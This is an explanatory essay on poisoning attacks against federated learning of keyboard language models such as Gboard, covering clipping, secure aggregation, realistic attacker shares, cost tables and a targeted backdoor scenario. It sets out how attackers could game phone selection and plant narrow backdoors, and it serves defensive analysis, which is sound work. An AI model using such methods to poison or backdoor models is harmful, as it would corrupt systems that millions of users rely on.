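Google trains the models behind its Android keyboard, Gboard, by federated learning, and Apple has used the method for Siri and its own keyboard. Gboard's system is the best documented. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty small language models, most with a separate population of phones for each language and country. Its estimates of these populations range from 0.83 million phones (Portuguese in Portugal) to 16.6 million (Portuguese in Brazil).

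At least 6,500 phones contribute to each round, which is 0.8 per cent of the smallest population and 0.04 per cent of the largest. Training takes between several hundred and several thousand rounds. After contributing, a phone must wait a fixed period, typically two to six days, before contributing again.

In Google's system, each phone clips its update and the server adds random noise to the total, so that the finished model reveals little about any one user. Clipping also limits the influence of a phone with poisoned data. It offers less protection against false updates, because in the published algorithm the phone does the clipping itself, and modified software could skip that step.

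A server that receives individual updates could check their size, but secure aggregation would prevent this. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a review by Google researchers, says that secure aggregation can handle thousands of phones per round and that Google uses it for some Gboard models. As of 2023, Xu and colleagues had used it for only two of their Gboard models because it slowed training noticeably.

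Google has since replaced this design for some keyboard models. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt the data, and they run inside protected hardware that is meant to hide the data even from Google. The phones therefore now share raw samples rather than summaries, though no other phone sees them.

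This should reduce what a dishonest phone can do. The phone no longer computes an update, so it can only supply false data, and the program can clip or compare individual phones' contributions without revealing them to anyone. Daly and colleagues tested privacy, speed and the number of phones reached, but report no poisoning tests.

The new system also changes how often each phone takes part. Google trained a Japanese model on the old system for 38 days. In that time, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. The server was more likely to select phones that were available often or when few others were. An attacker could exploit this by leaving phones plugged in and connected all day.

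The 3,000 rounds had 19.5 million places, or 0.55 per available phone. If the waiting period was six days, a phone that was always ready could have taken part up to seven times, about 13 times the average. An attacker with 0.1 per cent of the phones could then have filled up to 1.3 per cent of the places. In the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads before training and used them all about equally often, so an attacker with 0.1 per cent of the uploads would fill about 0.1 per cent of the places.

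### How many phones an attacker could control

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that most poisoning research assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. The attacker controls up to 25 per cent of clients in leading papers on attacks, and up to 50 per cent in papers on defences. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25 per cent would be 250 million phones.

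By one estimate, an attacker who only poisons data could realistically control at most 0.1 per cent of clients, and one who sends false updates at most 0.01 per cent. The second attacker has to break into each phone's software, avoid Android's security checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Someone with that much control over so many phones could make money more directly from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of clients, but could probably control the server too.

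The two limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google Research, which gave them good insight into such systems but also an interest in the systems' reputation.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested untargeted attacks at these levels. Such attacks are meant to make the model worse at everything. The table gives the model's accuracy when the server simply averages the updates.

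| Data set | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison data | 0.01% send false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The handwriting figures in Shejwalkar and colleagues' paper are uncertain, because another passage gives a loss of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for false updates. They still conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, contrary to earlier claims that one bad client can ruin it.

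The last column doesn't support this conclusion well. The false updates in these tests are so large that a single one destroys the model. Training works for a while only because the server picks just 25 to 50 clients per round. If it picks 50 and 0.01 per cent of all clients are compromised, an attacker appears in about one round in 200. The reported accuracy is also the highest the model reached during training, so a model that learned well and then collapsed would still score well. An operator who noticed the collapse could restore an earlier version, but the training would have failed.

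The evidence for simple defences is better. When the server limited the size of each update, attacks at the realistic levels lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on all three data sets. Even when 0.1 per cent of clients sent false updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5 points. More elaborate rules, such as the trimmed mean, prevented any drop in accuracy in that longer test, but Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that they are worth the extra computing. They also found that limiting how much data each phone may contribute was very effective against poisoned data.

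The later attack paper *BadSampler* (2024) also describes the attack literature as still far from practice, and tests its own attack within the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed.

The limits apply to systems with thousands to billions of clients. When banks or hospitals train a model together, there are at most about a hundred clients, so a single compromised one is at least about 1 per cent of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely in this setting, because the participants have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software.

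### What 0.1 per cent means among a million clients

In a system with a million phones, 0.1 per cent is 1,000 phones. The costs in the table are based on Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate of about $25 per phone. They don't include SIM cards, accounts, staff or the work of breaking into the software. The last two columns give the chance that at least one compromised phone takes part in a round.

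| Compromised share | Phones | Cost of phones | Chance in a round of 50 | Chance in a round of 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | $2,500 | 0.5% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $25,000 | 5% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 250,000 | $6.25 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At Gboard's round size, the compromised phones appear in about half of all rounds even at the lowest level. Random selection therefore protects much less than it did in the experiments, and the defence has to come from limits on each update.

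With 1,000 compromised phones, an average round includes 6.5 of them. If every update obeys the clipping limit, these phones can move the average update by at most 0.2 per cent of that limit. This small shift can still exceed the effect of Google's privacy noise. In any one direction, the phones can shift the sum of the updates by up to 13 times the clipping limit, while the noise in the 2023 system typically shifted it by about seven times the limit. The attacker can also push in the same direction every round, whereas the noise is random.

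Small systems look more exposed when an attack is measured by its cost rather than by the percentage of users it requires. For an app with a billion users, 0.01 per cent is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million. For a model with a million users, it is 100 phones, about as many as the 99 Weckert took on his walk. The cost depends on how many phones contribute to each model, which can be fewer than the number of people who have installed the app worldwide. Gboard's smallest model had only 0.83 million phones.

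The attack is easier when its target is narrow. Suppose the attacker's 1,000 phones try to make the keyboard suggest an insult after the name of a local politician, and only 5,000 honest users ever type that name. The attacker then controls one-sixth of the phones that supply data on what follows the name. The experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues don't cover this kind of attack. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. If that also holds in federated learning, knowing the percentage of all clients that an attacker controls isn't enough to judge how dangerous a backdoor is.

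### Poisoning that nobody notices

The known cases are probably not typical. Google recognised the campaigns against Gmail, the one-star ratings for CNN were conspicuous, and Weckert wanted publicity. A successful attacker would usually have good reason to keep quiet, and the operator might too.

Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator may not notice when poisoning holds a model at 80 per cent accuracy that could have reached 85, because the operator has no reliable benchmark and may take 80 per cent for the best possible result. Google compares new keyboard models with old ones on live users, which should catch a sudden deterioration. But the comparison could look normal if both models learned from the same compromised phones.

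These cases also don't help much in choosing a sharing rule. Gmail, the app stores and Maps all collect individual observations, so the attacks on them can't show whether sharing totals or recommendations would have been safer. Google's two keyboard systems allow a closer comparison because one received updates and the other raw data. Google trained a Japanese model on both, using 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each time. Adding the same simulated poisoned phones to both systems would test the sharing rule directly, although the researchers would also have to equalise how often each phone takes part.
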